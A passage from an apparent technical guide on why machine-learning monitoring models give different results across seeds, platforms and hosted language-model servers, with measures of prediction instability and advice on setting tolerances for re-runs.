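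A developer needs to make a package give the same random draws on every system only once, and everyone who uses it benefits. Some users' old seeds will give new results after the change, but only once. Someone publishing a monitoring model usually cannot rewrite the package but can choose one that already gives the same draws everywhere. For a model in R, randomForest is one candidate, although it is slower than ranger.

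Authors can also save the random choices themselves. For the fishing-vessel model, they could save the train/test split and the cases chosen for each of the 150 forests. The second record would be a tiny file of about 17,400 row numbers. Neither record would remove the Mac difference if it arises inside ranger, but both would protect the model against a change like the one in R 3.6.

For some kinds of model, saving the split between training and test data may be enough. In *I had run with TMVA BDT with the configure as*, a thread on a forum run by the physics laboratory CERN, users compared boosted trees on Linux and a Mac. Boosting grows each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it, and can do so without bootstrap samples. The users tried several ways of splitting the data, and the two computers gave different results only when the split was random.

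Reproducing a random forest also requires the random draws used to grow its trees. The ranger manual describes an option, `keep.inbag`, that records how many times each case appears in each tree's bootstrap sample, and another, `inbag`, that grows a new forest from that record. If each of the 150 forests had 500 trees, the record would contain 8.7 million small numbers, which is still manageable. Using it would make the Mac and Linux forests more similar, but their trees could still differ because the record does not include the random choice of variables at each split.

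Saving the trained model avoids nearly all the random draws. Wright's code stores the variable and cut-off for each question in each tree, so scoring a vessel only requires following the stored questions. However, ranger still breaks tied votes at random. Authors can prevent ties between two classes by growing an odd number of trees, or avoid the vote by using scores.

To reproduce the fishing-vessel model's published scores, outsiders would need all 150 saved forests and a record of which 30 to use for each vessel. Each vessel's score is an average from 30 forests that were not trained on that vessel. Using all 150 would cause leakage, because many of them were trained on the reported vessels.

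A saved model makes it easy to reproduce a list of flagged vessels, but it should come with the training code and not replace it.

Choosing one reference platform is simpler for the authors. Joo and colleagues in effect did this by reporting the Linux results in their paper. A Linux container makes this choice practical for outsiders with Macs because it includes its own C++ library.

Using a single reference platform makes the results match, but it can hide how much they depend on the platform. A vessel that is flagged on Linux but not on a Mac is a doubtful case, and it remains doubtful even if everyone uses Linux. Publishing results for several platforms, as Joo did in the code repository, reveals such cases. This requires one extra run, and outsiders with a Mac can then see which differences to expect and avoid mistaking them for their own errors.

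Results from two platforms represent only two of many possible forests, so authors can measure the variation better by running many seeds on one computer. Comparing platforms is more useful for checking whether random numbers explain the difference. If Mac and Linux results differ by about as much as results from two seeds on the same machine, random numbers are a sufficient explanation. A much larger gap would suggest that something else also differs between the computers.

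## Other causes of different results: arithmetic, parallel computing, file order and hosted models

Two computers can draw the same random numbers and still give the same case different scores. They may round differently, add numbers in a different order or read the input files in a different order. If a monitor sends text to a language model on a company's servers, the answer can also depend on how busy those servers are.

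### Why the order of addition matters

A computer usually stores decimals in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits, and it rounds after each calculation. The order of a sum can therefore change the total. In the 64-bit format that R uses,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose these are risk points and a model flags every case above 0.6. It flags this case if it adds the points in the first order but not in the second.

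A rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place rarely matters unless the program has to make a choice, such as whether a score is above the threshold or which of two almost equally good questions to put in a decision tree. If rounding changes which question is chosen, the rest of the tree can change too.

Rounding affects some models more than others. A random forest that sorts cases into two classes mostly counts cases, and whole numbers of this size add up exactly in any order, so rounding is probably a minor cause of differences in the fishing-vessel model. Gradient boosting, which Watson and colleagues used for one of their two illegal-fishing models, adds up decimals from successive trees, and an early difference can affect all the later trees.

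Neural networks often use 16-bit formats, which save memory but round much more coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The next number after 1 that this format can represent is about 1.0078. If the program adds the two small numbers first, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1, adding each small number gives a result that rounds back to 1.

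### Threads, libraries and graphics cards

Software changes the order of addition mostly to save time. A single thread (one stream of instructions, usually on one processor core) can add four numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Two threads can calculate a + b and c + d at the same time and then add the results, as (a + b) + (c + d). Each method gives the same total every time, but the two totals may differ in the last digits.

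Some programs add each thread's result to the total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then depends on which thread finishes first, so the total can change between two runs on the same machine. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), most graphics-card code for neural networks now avoids this, but some versions of a common step in training language models do not. Scoring cases with a finished model is therefore easier to repeat than training one.

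The order of calculations can be hard to control in H2O, a machine-learning program that people can use from R, Python or Stata. Stata's *H2O reproducibility* explains that H2O divides a table into chunks according to the number of cores in the computer, and that the number of chunks affects the order of its calculations. The same model with the same settings can therefore have slightly different accuracy on a computer with more cores. Limiting H2O to one thread does not solve this, because the number of chunks still depends on the number of cores, so an outsider needs to know how many cores the authors' computer had.

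H2O's early-stopping option can make the difference larger. It stops adding trees once accuracy no longer improves, but the interval between accuracy checks can vary from run to run, so one run might stop at 60 trees and another at 80. Stata recommends setting a fixed interval, such as a check after every tree.

R and Python usually leave matrix multiplication to a separate linear-algebra library, such as OpenBLAS, Intel's MKL or Apple's Accelerate. Each library splits up matrices differently, often depending on the processor, so identical model code can add the numbers in a different order on two computers.

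A library may time several methods and use the fastest. Hill (2025), in *Parallélisme et reproductibilité de modèles stochastiques*, describes a physics simulation that used such a library, FFTW. The results of two runs under the same conditions differed between the fourth and seventh decimal places. Making FFTW repeatable slowed the simulation by about 17 percent. Gundersen and colleagues warn of a similar feature in cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks.

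Graphics cards divide a calculation among thousands of small cores, and different cards may divide it differently. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program gave the same result every time on one card and a different but equally repeatable result on another.

The developers of Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, list everything that must match before a user can expect identical output:

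- the versions of Stan, of the interface (such as RStan) and of the language behind it
- the versions of the C++ libraries that Stan includes
- the version of the operating system
- the hardware, including the processor, motherboard and memory
- the compiler, with its version, settings and linked libraries
- the seed, chain number, starting values and data, down to the last bit

Compiling the same code with a different optimisation setting can change the results. The developers say that a computer kept offline for ten years should still give the same output. Few outsiders will have the same hardware as the authors, so for software like this an agreed tolerance is more realistic than an exact match.

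### Brain scans on different computers

Brain-imaging researchers measured early on how much such small differences can grow. Their computers are now obsolete, but their experiments separate the causes unusually well.

In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) analysed scans of 30 people using FreeSurfer, a program that measures the volume of brain structures and the thickness of the cortex. They used three versions of FreeSurfer, several Macs and a Hewlett-Packard (HP) workstation running Linux. The table shows the size of the differences in measured volume, regardless of direction.

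| What changed | Average difference in volume | Largest average difference for any structure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat run on the same workstation) | None | None |
| Mac operating system, 10.5 to 10.6 | 3.3–4.1% | 37% |
| Workstation, Mac to HP | 3.4–4.3% | 55% |
| FreeSurfer, version 4.3.1 or 4.5.0 to 5.0.0 | 8.6–8.9% | 64% |

Running eight analyses at once made no difference, and all the Macs with the same operating system gave identical results. One Mac could start under either version of the operating system, so the second row shows the effect of the operating system alone. The third row is harder to interpret, because the Macs ran a 32-bit version of FreeSurfer and the HP ran a 64-bit version.

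The volume increases and decreases between Mac and HP nearly cancelled out, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Comparing averages for patients and healthy people might therefore not reveal these differences. But a monitoring model scores individuals, and a 4 percent change in a brain volume could move one patient across a threshold.

Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, traced such differences to their source by running the same software on two groups of Linux computers with Intel processors. The groups had different versions of a mathematical library, one from 2006 and the other from 2013.

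A simple program that removes everything but the brain from a scan gave identical results for all 150 people. A more complex one, which outlines 15 structures deep in the brain, gave identical outlines in 286 of 2,250 cases. Most of the others were very similar, but the worst pair had an overlap score of 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

Glatard and colleagues recorded the program's calls to the mathematical library as it processed one person's scan. The results on the two systems matched for about 43 million calls, until the cosine function returned numbers that differed in a single binary digit. Soon the program rounded some numbers to different whole numbers on the two systems. After that, the two runs no longer called the same functions, probably because the program uses rounded numbers to decide how many times to repeat certain steps. The team recommended more precise arithmetic in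 the sensitive parts of the software.

A later study, *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines*, found that only a few steps gave different results on different operating systems, but their effects spread widely and substantially changed the structures that FreeSurfer outlined. An outsider who tests each step separately, with identical input, could miss how large the final difference is. *Open-source platforms to investigate analytical flexibility in neuroimaging* (2025) still lists the operating system, hardware and parallel settings as things that can affect results.

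### File order

A program that reads all the files in a folder may receive them in a different order on different systems. Bhandari Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Leptazolines A–D*, found this problem in Python scripts that chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. The scripts relied on the order of the files without sorting them, so they gave different answers for the same files on different operating systems. Unlike rounding differences, which leave several equally acceptable answers, this bug made some of the answers wrong. Sorting the list of files fixes it.

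File order can change a model's results even when the seed is fixed. Suppose the fishing data comes as one file per year, and the code stacks the files in whatever order the system lists them. Row 40 could then be a longliner on one computer and a trawler on another. Both computers would draw the number 40 for the first bootstrap sample, but they would train the tree on different vessels.

Databases can cause the same problem, because they may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one. Sorting by name can also give different orders on different computers, because in R the language settings can determine whether capital letters come before small ones. The simplest protection is to sort the table by a unique number just before the first random draw.

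### Measurements on neural networks

Yuan and colleagues tested four language models on mathematics and programming questions. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics card, two or four cards, and three batch sizes (the number of questions the computer processes together). They turned off random sampling, so any variation came from the arithmetic.

One model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16, but did not vary in a 32-bit format. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is only about three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was only 1 point.

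The answers varied far more than the accuracy did, so comparing only the accuracy figures would have made the runs look nearly identical. On that larger set, more than 90 percent of the model's answers were worded differently between set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 percent in the 32-bit format.

Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles the memory and the running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest storing the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before calculating with it. This method uses about a third less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4 percent of the answers differed.

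Results also vary in other kinds of neural network. Hill reports differences of up to 5 percent from the graphics card alone in one that groups medical data. Exact agreement is possible but can take much more programming and computing time. To make the physics simulation give identical results on a processor and a graphics card, Hill's colleagues had to write their own versions of functions such as sine and square root. The repeatable version ran 20 times slower on the graphics card.

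### Monitors built on a hosted language model

An authority might use a language model to read news reports or inspection notes and pick out the cases that need attention. Often it sends the text to a provider's servers instead of running the model itself. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally draws each token at random from the likely candidates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always take the most probable token. Even then, repeated runs on the same text often give different answers.

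To save time, a server processes requests from several people in one batch, whose size depends on how many requests are coming in. The software divides the calculation differently for small and large batches, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The most probable token usually stays the same, but if two candidates are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

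Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that a server produced one at a time with answers to the same requests under normal load. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost nothing in common.

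This suggests that a monitor that answers only "yes" or "no" is more likely to give the same result when re-run than one that reasons at length first, because a long answer has more points where two possible next words are almost equally probable. But even a one-word answer can change if "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable, and an authority would most want consistency in those doubtful cases.

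Researchers disagree about the exact mechanism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this plays no part when a trained language model produces text. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics card and got the same result each time. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation seems better supported, because Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and batch size in their experiments and did not test whether a single set-up varies by itself. It is also more hopeful, because software can be written to give the same result for every batch size.

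### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that each request's numbers are always added in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon offered similar modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one test produced up to 18 different answers in 50 attempts without the new mode and only one with it. Because the mode is slower, LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

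The slowdown can affect everyone on the server. When Gond and colleagues ran ten ordinary requests alongside one that needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output was 415 tokens a second, compared with 931 in normal mode. Their own system generates the answer at full speed, then recalculates short stretches of it in a batch of fixed size and replaces anything that does not match. Requests that do not need repeatable answers skip the check.

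*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each new prompt separately, then pads every batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system with specially written calculations and fixed software versions, and reports the smallest slowdown.

| Work | How it keeps the calculation the same | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | One order of addition for all batch sizes | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests |
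| LMSYS | The same approach, with faster code | 34% more time on average in the two fastest versions |
| Gond and colleagues | Checks the answer in batches of fixed size | Depends on how many requests need checking |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fills up each batch to a fixed size | 32.6 milliseconds per step instead of 19.4 |
| *EigenAI* | Special code and fixed software versions | About 1.8% more time per answer |

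These figures show that the time these methods take depends heavily on how well engineers have tuned the code, but they don't show which method is best because they come from different models and computers. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, the approach that uses one order of addition took 88.4 milliseconds per step.

The repeatable modes do not always work as intended. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw numbers from which a model chooses each token. They varied the batch, the way the server split up a long prompt and whether it reused earlier calculations. vLLM's repeatable mode passed all 784 comparisons with Llama3.1-8B, but with Gemma3-4B the repeatable modes of both vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons of every kind. This is a strict test, because a difference in the last digit often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

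Vosti, the team's own server program, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang and so far runs only on a single graphics card.

All these methods require the model, software and hardware to stay the same, so a hosted service's answers may change when the provider buys new graphics cards. Its customers also usually cannot see the batch size or choose the server's mode. An authority that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can do both, which is a strong reason to prefer such a model for decisions that people may challenge.

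### When the provider retires a model

Providers replace their models, and once a version is gone, outsiders can no longer re-run a monitor that used it, even if its prompt and settings were recorded.

Outsiders can still check much of the work if the authors saved the input texts, the full prompts and the model's raw outputs. They can test whether the code turns those outputs into the reported flags, recalculate the accuracy and try other thresholds. They can also compare an output with the original text to look for misinterpretations.

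Once a hosted model is no longer available, readers cannot score a new case or change one detail, as Lighthouse Reports did with gender in Rotterdam, to see how it affects the score. Authors who use a hosted model can partly make up for this by running such tests themselves while the model is available. They can also score every case several times and save all the answers, so later readers can see which cases were doubtful.

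Giving the same texts to a newer model is a replication. If the newer model flags the same cases, that supports the original claim, but different results do not show that the authors reported theirs wrongly.

Authors should record the exact version of a hosted model, because the provider may use the same product name for a series of different models. If a model can be downloaded, they can archive the file and publish its checksum.

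### Finding the cause of a difference

When a re-run gives different numbers, the first step is to run the code twice on the same computer. If those two runs differ from each other, the cause is probably an unset seed or parallel threads. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the causes that are easiest to check and to change only one thing at a time.

1. **Versions.** Compare the versions of the language, packages and libraries with the authors' list. In the FreeSurfer study, a major new version of the program had about twice the effect of a different workstation. A new version can also change what a seed does, as happened when Stan replaced its random-number generator in version 2.35.
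2. **Inputs.** Compare the checksums of the input files, then the order of the rows. If the code saves a table after each step, the first table that differs shows where the problem begins. *Neurodesk*, which repeated some of the tests by Glatard and colleagues, compared checksums first and measured the size of a difference only where they did not match.
3. **Seeds.** Print the first few random numbers on both computers. If they differ despite the same seed and versions, the distribution functions may be responsible. Check too that every generator has a seed, since Hill found three separate generators in the medical grouping model.
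4. **Threads.** Run the code with one thread on both computers. For H2O, use a computer with the same number of cores as the authors had.
5. **Hardware.** Run the same container on a different processor, or move the calculation from the graphics card to the main processor. This comes last because it takes the most effort and few outsiders have several kinds of hardware.

If none of this explains the difference, it may be no larger than chance would produce. In *Replication issue between macOS and Windows*, a thread on a forum for Stan users, someone suggests running six or ten chains (separate random runs of the same model) on each system and pooling them. If the pooled chains agree about as well as those from a single system, probably neither computer is at fault.

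## Measuring how much predictions change, and reporting it

Random forests trained with different random numbers give slightly different scores. The numbers can differ because someone changed the seed or because a Mac and a Linux machine generate them differently. An outsider who sees a difference in scores needs to know how large it normally is. The model's developers can measure this by training the model many times with different seeds and comparing the scores case by case.

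### One seed or many

Many authors fix one seed and stop there. This makes the run repeatable, which an authority needs if somebody challenges its list. It also helps people find mistakes, because it rules out a different seed as the reason two runs on the same platform differ.

However, a fixed seed hides how much the results depend on it, and it gives the authors something to choose. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, imagine a statistician whose analysis of a drug trial shows no effect. The statistician sets a new seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. The authors of a monitoring model might be tempted to publish whichever seed gives the best recall. The fishing-vessel model flagged 64 of 72 reported cases, so one lucky flip would raise its recall from 0.89 to 0.90. (Its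 authors averaged over three seeds, which leaves less room for luck.)

Changing the random seed can change whether a result is statistically significant. Epidemiologists used data on 10,038 pregnant women in the United States to estimate whether eating plenty of fruit and vegetables lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. They repeated the analysis with 5,000 seeds. Two seeds both gave an estimate of about two fewer cases per 100 women, but their p-values were 0.022 and 0.052, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

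The spread of the estimates depended heavily on the choice of learning methods. When the team combined six methods, some of which use no random numbers, the middle half of the estimates spanned 1 case per 1,000 women. With only random forests and a small neural network, it spanned 13 per 1,000, and another 293 seeds gave impossible answers, such as a risk that fell by more than 100 percentage points.

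Few researchers check how much their predictions change with the random seed. In *Run, Forest, Run?*, Liem and Panichella (2020) surveyed 45 papers that used machine learning to predict faults and similar problems in software, and found only four that re-ran their models with different seeds.

Researchers can get the benefits of both approaches by fixing a list of seeds in advance. Liem and Panichella numbered their experimental runs from 1 to 100 and used each run's number as its seed, which left them no seeds to choose. A monitoring team could publish the predictions from seed 1, or an average over all the seeds, and report how much the predictions varied between runs. For the fishing-vessel model, 100 runs would mean growing 15,000 forests on about 116 cases each, which is probably manageable on an ordinary computer. For a large neural network, 100 runs may be impractical, but even five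 would be better than one.

### Four measures of change

| Measure | How to calculate it for two runs | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score change | Find the case whose score differs most between the runs | Whether the change affects any decision |
| Number of flips | Count the cases that only one of the runs flags | How close those cases were to the threshold |
| Overlap of the top-ranked cases | Take, say, the top 1,000 in each run and calculate the share that appears in both | Changes in order within the top 1,000, or anywhere below it |
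| Change in the reported total | Subtract the number of flagged cases in one run from the number in the other | Flips in opposite directions, which cancel out |

The two lists described earlier each have 1,000 names and share 970 of them, an overlap of 97 percent. Another common definition divides the 970 shared names by the 1,030 that appear on either list, which gives 94 percent. Authors should therefore state which formula they used.

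With more than two runs, each case can have its own flip rate. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define this as the share of all pairs of runs that disagree about the case. If k out of R runs flag it, the flip rate is

2k(R − k) / (R(R − 1)).

If 80 of 100 runs flag a case, its flip rate is 0.32. The flip rate peaks at about 0.5, when half the runs flag the case and the classification is no better than a coin toss.

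For scores, Miller and Blume use the width of the range that holds the middle 95 percent of a case's scores. This is steadier than the largest change, which tends to grow with the number of runs. They also recommend checking whether predictions vary more for some groups than for others. For fishing vessels, that means calculating each measure separately for trawlers, longliners and so on.

### How often a borderline case flips

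In the earlier example of a forest with 500 trees, a borderline score typically moved by about 0.02 when the seed changed. The same arithmetic gives the chance that two runs disagree about a case. If each of B trees flags the case with probability p, the standard error of its score (the typical distance from p) is

√(p(1 − p)/B).

With p = 0.52 and 500 trees, the standard error is 0.022. If the threshold is 0.5, p is 0.9 standard errors above it, so about 81.5 percent of runs flag the case. The probability that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.815 × 0.185, or about 30 percent. With 5,000 trees, the standard error falls to 0.007 and two runs disagree about 0.5 percent of the time.

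| Chance that one tree flags the case (p) | Two runs disagree, 500 trees | Two runs disagree, 5,000 trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.505 | 48% | 36% |
| 0.52 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 0.55 | 2% | Practically never |

Growing more trees reduces disagreement between runs less for a whole list of cases than for the single case at 0.52. If 10,000 cases have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs with 500 trees will disagree on about 250 of them. With 5,000 trees, they will still disagree on about 80, because some cases are always very close to the threshold.

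These figures assume that both runs use the same training data and threshold, that each tree is randomized independently, and that each tree outputs yes or no. If the trees output probabilities instead, the scores usually vary less.

The fishing-vessel model does not fit these assumptions well. All the trees in one forest share the same random choice of unlabelled cases, so only growing more forests, not more trees in each forest, would average out the effect of that choice. The threshold can also move a little from run to run.

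### The fishing-vessel model's confidence levels

Joo and colleagues report a confidence level for every classification. To calculate it, they fit a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1, to the vessel-year's 30 scores. Two parameters, a and b, determine where the curve peaks and how broad it is. The confidence level is the share of the area under the curve that lies above the threshold if the model flags the vessel, or below the threshold if it does not.

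For example, take 30 scores with an average m of 0.6 and a standard deviation s of 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5. A simple way to fit the curve is to give it the same average and spread as the scores:

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 = 0.24/0.04 − 1 = 5

a = 0.6 × 5 = 3, and b = 5 − 3 = 2.

About 69 percent of this curve lies above 0.5, so the confidence level is 0.69. If the scores had the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.1, the confidence level would be 0.84.

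Joo and colleagues report that 94 percent of classifications had a confidence level above 80 percent. Subtracting the counts in their tables shows that the other 6,047 of the 107,381 vessel-years had a level of 80 percent or less.

| Vessel type | Flagged, confidence 80% or less | Not flagged, confidence 80% or less | Share of all vessel-years of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longliners | 1,281 | 990 | 11% |
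| Squid jiggers | 302 | 198 | 8% |
| Purse seiners | 382 | 158 | 10% |
| Trawlers | 1,294 | 1,442 | 4% |
| All | 3,259 | 2,788 | 6% |

Trawlers appear the most stable in the last column only because the model leaves nearly all of them unflagged. Of the trawlers it does flag, 31 percent are flagged with low confidence. An inspector with a flagged trawler in port should therefore check the confidence level as well as the flag.

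The figure of 6,047 probably overstates how many vessel-years would flip in a re-run. The Beta curve describes the spread of single scores, but the classification depends on the average of 30, which varies much less. In the example with a confidence level of 0.69, the average would have a standard error of about 0.2/√30, or 0.037, if the scores were independent. It would then lie nearly three standard errors above the threshold and would rarely flip. (The scores are not fully independent, because the ten from each seed share the same division of the data into five groups, so the true standard error is probably somewhat larger.)

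The confidence level measures only the variation that comes from the algorithm itself. Joo and colleagues warn that high confidence "does not guarantee that the model is correct". All 30 scores depend on the same unrepresentative reports and incomplete tracking data, so the forests can produce similar scores that are all wrong.

Low confidence shows only that a vessel scores near the threshold, and is not evidence about what happens on board. Joo and colleagues themselves seem to read too much into the measure at one point. The model flagged 93 percent of squid jiggers, and confidence was low for 46 percent of the rest. They suggest that the share associated with forced labour may therefore be even higher than 93 percent.

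### How much the seed matters in practice

Liem and Panichella tested how seeds affect model performance on 26 software datasets. They used three types of model that involve random numbers, each in three software libraries. They trained every combination with 100 seeds, keeping the split between training and test data fixed, and recorded the gap between the best and worst performance. In a separate experiment, they tried 100 random splits of each dataset.

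The gaps between seeds were smaller than the gaps between divisions, and they shrank as the datasets got larger. In some cases, changing the division moved the AUC by more than 0.4. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.) The worst dataset had only 11 faulty components out of 492, so some of the ten test groups may have contained none. The fishing-vessel model also has 11 reported trawlers to divide among five groups, so for trawlers the division may well matter more than how the trees are grown.

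The effect of the seed also depended on the library. Decision trees from R and the program Weka performed almost the same whatever the seed, while the performance of those from scikit-learn varied noticeably.

Overall performance can stay the same while individual predictions change. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues repeatedly trained the same neural networks on the same health records. The usual performance measures were stable, but results for individual patients could differ significantly. According to Miller and Blume, the ranking of the high-risk patients also changed, which matters when a hospital has room for only some of them.

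Miller and Blume measured the size of the effect with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. They trained a neural network 100 times on the same 500 patients, changing only the seed. Its accuracy was about 73 percent and hardly varied between runs. But for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle 95 percent of each person's scores typically spanned 14 percentage points. Logistic regression, fitted with a method that uses no random numbers, gave identical scores every time and was about as accurate.

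They also trained the models on fresh samples of 500 patients. In their table, the neural network's typical span with new data was 49 percentage points, about three and a half times the span from changing the seed, although they describe the two sources of variation as comparable. Even logistic regression had a span of 26 points with new data. A model can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on which cases happened to be in its training data.

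Their results for real heart-attack patients show why authors should report both score changes and flips. The decision threshold was a 7 percent risk of dying within 30 days. The neural network's scores varied a lot for high-risk patients, but much of this variation occurred too far above the threshold to change a decision.

### Changing the training data

A re-run uses the original data, so its tolerance should include only the variation from random seeds. Someone on the list may ask more broadly whether the model would still have flagged them if it had been trained on a different but equally good set of past cases.

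Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend that researchers who build a model also measure how much its predictions change. The researchers draw at least 200 bootstrap samples, each as large as the original dataset, and repeat the whole model-building process on each one. They then compare each person's new predictions with the original prediction. The average difference, ignoring direction, is called the mean absolute prediction error.

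Riley and Collins distinguish stability in the average risk, in the overall spread of risks, in subgroups and in individuals. Individual predictions are usually the least stable. In one simulation, they built 1,000 models, each from a different sample of 100 people. Nearly all the models put the average risk between 0.42 and 0.58, but for one person with a true risk of about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. The fishing-vessel model flags 28 percent of vessel-years. If another version of it flagged the same share, that would be weak evidence that it flagged the same vessels.

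A random forest's settings can greatly affect how much its predictions change. Riley and Collins trained one on 752 heart-attack patients, 53 of whom had died. With the software's default settings, the mean absolute prediction error was 0.047, which is large when the overall risk of death is 0.07. A patient with an original prediction of 0.1 could get anything from 0 to 0.5. Limiting each tree to three levels of questions reduced the average error to 0.019. Some of the original instability may have come from the seed, because the default forest had only 100 trees. With that many trees, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.03 for a score of 0.1.

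Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured flips directly using self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples of the data agree about a case. This is 1 minus the flip rate. They trained 101 random forests on bootstrap samples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Self-consistency was about 0.5 for nearly a quarter of the people in the test data, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary. It was below 0.7 for about half, which means roughly one forest in five or more disagreed with the majority about each of them.

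Predictions can also be less stable for some groups than for others. In a dataset for predicting people's incomes, Cooper and colleagues found more arbitrary predictions for men than for women. In the COMPAS dataset, they found practically no difference by race.

Some authors now publish such figures for their own models. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* describes a model, built from data on only 49 patients, that uses brain scans to predict whether a drug will help people with a hormone disorder. The team trained 1,000 more models on bootstrap samples, and on average 26.3 percent of them classified a patient differently from the published model. For six patients, most of the new models gave the opposite answer. Doctors need to know this before they rely on the model.

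### Averaging until the seed stops mattering

With enough computing time, authors can reduce the effect of the seed as far as they like. They can do this by training many models, each with its own seed and its own random subsample of the data, and averaging the predictions. Williams and Schuler proved that this works for any learning method whose predictions lie between 0 and 1.

They call a method seed-stable if two runs with different seeds differ by ε or more with a probability of at most δ. The authors choose both numbers. To achieve this for all k cases at once, it is enough to average V models, where

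V ≥ (ln(2k/δ)/ε²) × (4v² + 2ε/3).

Here v² is the largest variance of a single model's score across all cases. It cannot exceed 1/4, so authors can always calculate a number of models that is certain to be enough.

Williams and Schuler tried this with a small neural network and one test case. They set both ε and δ to 0.1, for which the formula gives 320 models. Averaging reduced the share of pairs of seeds whose predictions were more than 0.1 apart from 75 percent to zero.

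Halving ε, the allowed change in a score, roughly quadruples the number of models needed. For a model with 107,381 cases, like the one for fishing vessels, a 95 percent guarantee that no score changes by 0.02 or more would take about 38,700 models in the worst case. If scores from single models had a standard deviation of at most 0.1, about 2,000 models would be enough. Fewer may be enough in practice because the formula is conservative.

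A faster approach is to keep adding models until the measured variation is small enough. Williams and Schuler developed a version for estimating the effect of a treatment. It took about 20 seconds in their test, while the only other method that met the same target took about 10 minutes.

The proof limits how far scores move, but it does not rule out flips. A case whose long-run average is exactly at the threshold will flip between about half of all pairs of runs, no matter how many models go into each average. But if no score moves by as much as 0.02 and the threshold stays fixed, only cases within 0.02 of the threshold can flip. The authors can then mark those cases as doubtful in the published list and treat the rest as settled.

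### Setting a tolerance

The authors are in the best position to set a tolerance, because they can measure the normal variation before anyone else tries a re-run.

1. Choose the seeds, for example 1 to 100, and run the model with each of them on one computer. Save every score and the threshold from each run.
2. Calculate the four measures for every pair of runs. With 100 runs there are 4,950 pairs.
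3. For each measure, find the limit that 95 percent of the pairs stay within.
4. Publish these limits with the code, and say which kind of re-run they apply to.

A re-run in the authors' container with the same seed should normally match exactly, or to within a stated rounding error. The wider limits are for re-runs on another platform, where the random draws differ as if the seed had changed. For example, if 95 percent of the authors' pairs of runs had at most 450 flips, a Mac user who finds 300 has no reason to suspect a mistake, but one who finds 3,000 should look for another cause.

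If the threshold depends on the scores, it helps to count the flips twice, once with the original threshold and once with the recalculated one. The difference shows how many cases flipped only because the threshold moved.

A sound re-run will exceed each limit about one time in 20, and at least one of the four limits up to one time in five. Narrowly exceeding a limit is therefore a reason to run several more seeds and compare the results as a group. The outsider should decide how many seeds to run beforehand, since trying seeds until one passes repeats the mistake of the statistician with the drug trial.

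Small errors can go undetected within a tolerance. A bug that corrupts the data for 50 vessels might cause fewer flips than a new seed does, so an exact match in a container is still the better test of whether the code and data are right. An unstable model also automatically gets a wide tolerance. Staying within it doesn't show that the variation is acceptable, which depends on what happens to the people on the list.

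### What to do with cases that flip

The simplest step is to publish, next to each score, the share of runs that flagged the case. This share is an estimate. If all 20 runs flag a vessel, up to 14 percent of further runs might still not flag it. If all 100 runs flag it, that figure drops to 3 percent.

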